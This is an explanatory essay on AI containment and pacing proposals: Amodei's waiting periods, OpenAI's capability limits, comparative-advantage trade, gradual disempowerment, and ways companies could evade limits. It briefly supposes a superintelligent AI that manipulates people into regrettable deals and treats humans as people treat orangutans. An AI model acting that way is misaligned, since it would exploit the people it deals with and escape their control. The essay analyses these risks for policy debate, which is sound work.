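In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2023) argues for a looser kind of control that he calls containment, a set of technical, social and legal guardrails. He doubts that regulation alone can provide them. AI does badly on most of his criteria for how easily people can contain a technology, because it has many uses, consists largely of software, and gives countries a large strategic advantage. However, making advanced chips takes rare machines and skills, which gives governments something to control. He also thinks people are less likely to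 lose control of a technology that needs human intervention by design, so for him joint work is one form of containment.

The most recent proposals concern the speed of AI development. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz). Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

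In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow down now. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

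In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law with a speed limit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he distinguishes AI that helps people develop AI from AI that builds its successor without them. A company with a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one, except for safety work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the speed limit is meant to keep humans in the loop of AI development. Weston and Foerster's proposal would need this sort of rule.

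On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human empowerment as the reason both for building AI and for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reported that the limits could rise as human abilities grow. This resembles Foresight Institute's advice to strengthen people instead of weakening AI, except that OpenAI would hold back AI's capabilities until human abilities grow.

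| Proposal | Joint work it would keep | Limit it wants or needs |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Trade between people and many AI systems | Secure computers and no dominant party |
| Weston and Foerster | Human and AI researchers improving AI | Some brake on research without people |
| Brynjolfsson; Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson | Work in which AI makes people more valuable | Mostly taxes and funding, not bans |
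| Aguirre | People using powerful tools | No AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable |
| Suleyman | Technology that needs human intervention | Guardrails at many levels |
| Amodei | AI development with people in the loop | Waiting periods and safety thresholds |

### Comparative advantage

Foresight Institute accepts that AI may eventually outperform people at everything, but argues that trade could still benefit both. It bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by specialising in the tasks that require it to give up the least other work.

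| | Designs per hour | Pages per hour | Designs given up for each page |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

Suppose an AI is better than a person at both making designs and checking pages. The AI could make two designs in the time it takes to check one page, while the person could make only one design in the time she takes to check three. If she spends an hour checking three pages for the AI's owner in exchange for three designs, she gets three times as many designs as she could have made in that hour. The owner gives up three designs, instead of the six the AI could have made in the time it would need to check those pages itself.

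This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't guarantee her a living. In six minutes, the AI can check the three pages that take her an hour, so the owner won't pay her more per hour than six minutes of the AI's time costs. If the AI costs $10 an hour, she can earn at most $1 an hour. If the AI's cost falls to ten cents an hour, she can earn at most one cent, while her food and rent may cost as much as before.

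She does better if AI stays scarce. If demand for computing power pushes the cost of the AI to $300 an hour, her hour could be worth up to $30. Whether trade supports people therefore depends on both how much AI there is and how good it is. A cap on computing power, which Aguirre supports for other reasons, might protect her income where better teamwork would not, though everyone would get fewer designs.

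Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators that shows a similar turning point. In the model, wages rise with productivity while AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it can replace whole workers. Nobody can yet say how close any real economy is to that point.

### The orangutan objection

The trade might also never happen. If briefing the person and checking her work took ten minutes of the AI's time, and the AI could do that work itself in six, the owner would do better not to involve her. Similarly, orangutans have abilities that people lack, so in theory they have a comparative advantage in something, yet people don't trade with them and have taken much of their forest. Critics of voluntary cooperation expect superintelligent AI to treat people the same way. They also point to chess, where the best player is no longer a human-computer team.

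The objection also applies to trades that do take place. People make predictable mistakes, and a superintelligent trader could offer deals that they accept and later regret. Somebody would have to work out which deals are good for people. That requires knowing what people value, and voluntary exchange was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The problem already exists with gambling and addictive apps, and it would get worse as the gap in ability between people and AI grew.

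Foresight Institute replies that animals suffered because there were no rules for voluntary dealings between species, and that people can set up such rules before advanced AI arrives. Unlike orangutans, which never legally owned the forest or helped design humans, people start out owning the computers and writing the laws, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how likely people are to lose control. But the reply works only if the rules still bind systems much more capable than the people who wrote them, so it strengthens the case for enforceable limits.

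### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without any AI breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even if each decision to replace some of these people with AI is voluntary and sensible, together the decisions leave institutions with less reason to consider what people want. Companies that no longer depend on workers can also use their wealth to change the laws that protect everyone else.

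If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI companies come to pay 90 per cent of its taxes, it can ignore the strike but not the companies. This shift in power can happen without anyone stealing anything or being forced to trade.

One reply is that people can keep their influence after they stop being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote and own property, and many governments spend a great deal on them. However, governments need workers, who expect to retire themselves, so retired people's position might be weaker in a country where hardly anyone worked.

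Another reply is that AI systems that faithfully serve their owners would warn them if they were losing power and help them resist. If so, power is more likely to pass to a small group of owners than to be lost by everyone. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would be in charge, but it offers little to people who own no AI. Aguirre would give everyone access to assistants with a duty to put their users first, and would have public funds hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends. Assistants can tell people that they are losing influence but can't make governments depend on their citizens again.

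Oil-rich states are perhaps the closest real comparison to a country where AI does most of the work, because oil lets a government raise money without relying on many workers. Several give their citizens little say in government, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people should secure their rights and their share of the income before AI replaces most of their work. The comparison is loose, since even an oil state needs human police and officials.

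### Evading the limits

Restriction has its own incentive problem, because each AI company might prefer that everyone slow down but still gain by racing, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

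Amodei proposes making compliance visible and then compulsory. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and could check whether it was following its own rules. For China, he favours talks and continued limits on chip exports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused and that Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

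Even companies willing to accept restrictions may fall short. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could satisfy a reporting rule without revealing much, and that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's self-imposed waiting period is only 14 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) relays a claim that the company is developing AI twice as fast as it did last year.

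The proposed speed limit is also fairly loose. If building a model took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six generations a year, and a wait of 14 days would allow 26. Training takes time, so the real numbers would be lower, but this helps explain why Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast". A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps so small that no new model counted as much more capable than the last.

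Some critics therefore want stronger limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes a cap on risk, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk per month, enforced by outside assessors. A monthly risk of 1 per cent would add up to about 11 per cent over a year. The assessors would need to measure such risks, but Common Dreams reports that two of the project's researchers doubt that anyone can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become.

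### Who gains power, and who waits

Rules that few companies can afford to follow may protect those companies from competition. The two AI Futures Project researchers warn that Amodei's plan could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", and China's Global Times accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. A state strong enough to enforce the limits could also abuse its power, and Suleyman warns against containment so invasive that it risks creating a dystopia.

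Restrictionists have some answers. Amodei would apply his rules only to the leading companies, let states set stricter ones, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Aguirre argues that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than banning it would, whoever ended up in control. Models that anyone can download spread power more widely, but users can remove their safeguards, so he would restrict their release and rely on public and nonprofit AI to spread the benefits. That might work, but people would have to trust institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

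Limits on AI also lead to deaths if they delay cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Aguirre calls the slower progress "a real cost" but argues that AI tools can provide most of the benefits. He adds that almost everyone will still get to enjoy superintelligence if people wait until it is safe, though this doesn't account for those who die in the meantime.

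About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a rough calculation suggests that delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost, on average, if the delay lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if AI would prevent fewer deaths, or if future generations count as well. But a delay that nobody uses for safety research may not reduce the risk, and it could increase the risk if a less careful developer took the lead. Someone who thinks such a disaster is nearly impossible will see little to gain by waiting. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually result from different expectations about how fast AI will improve and what it will be able to do.
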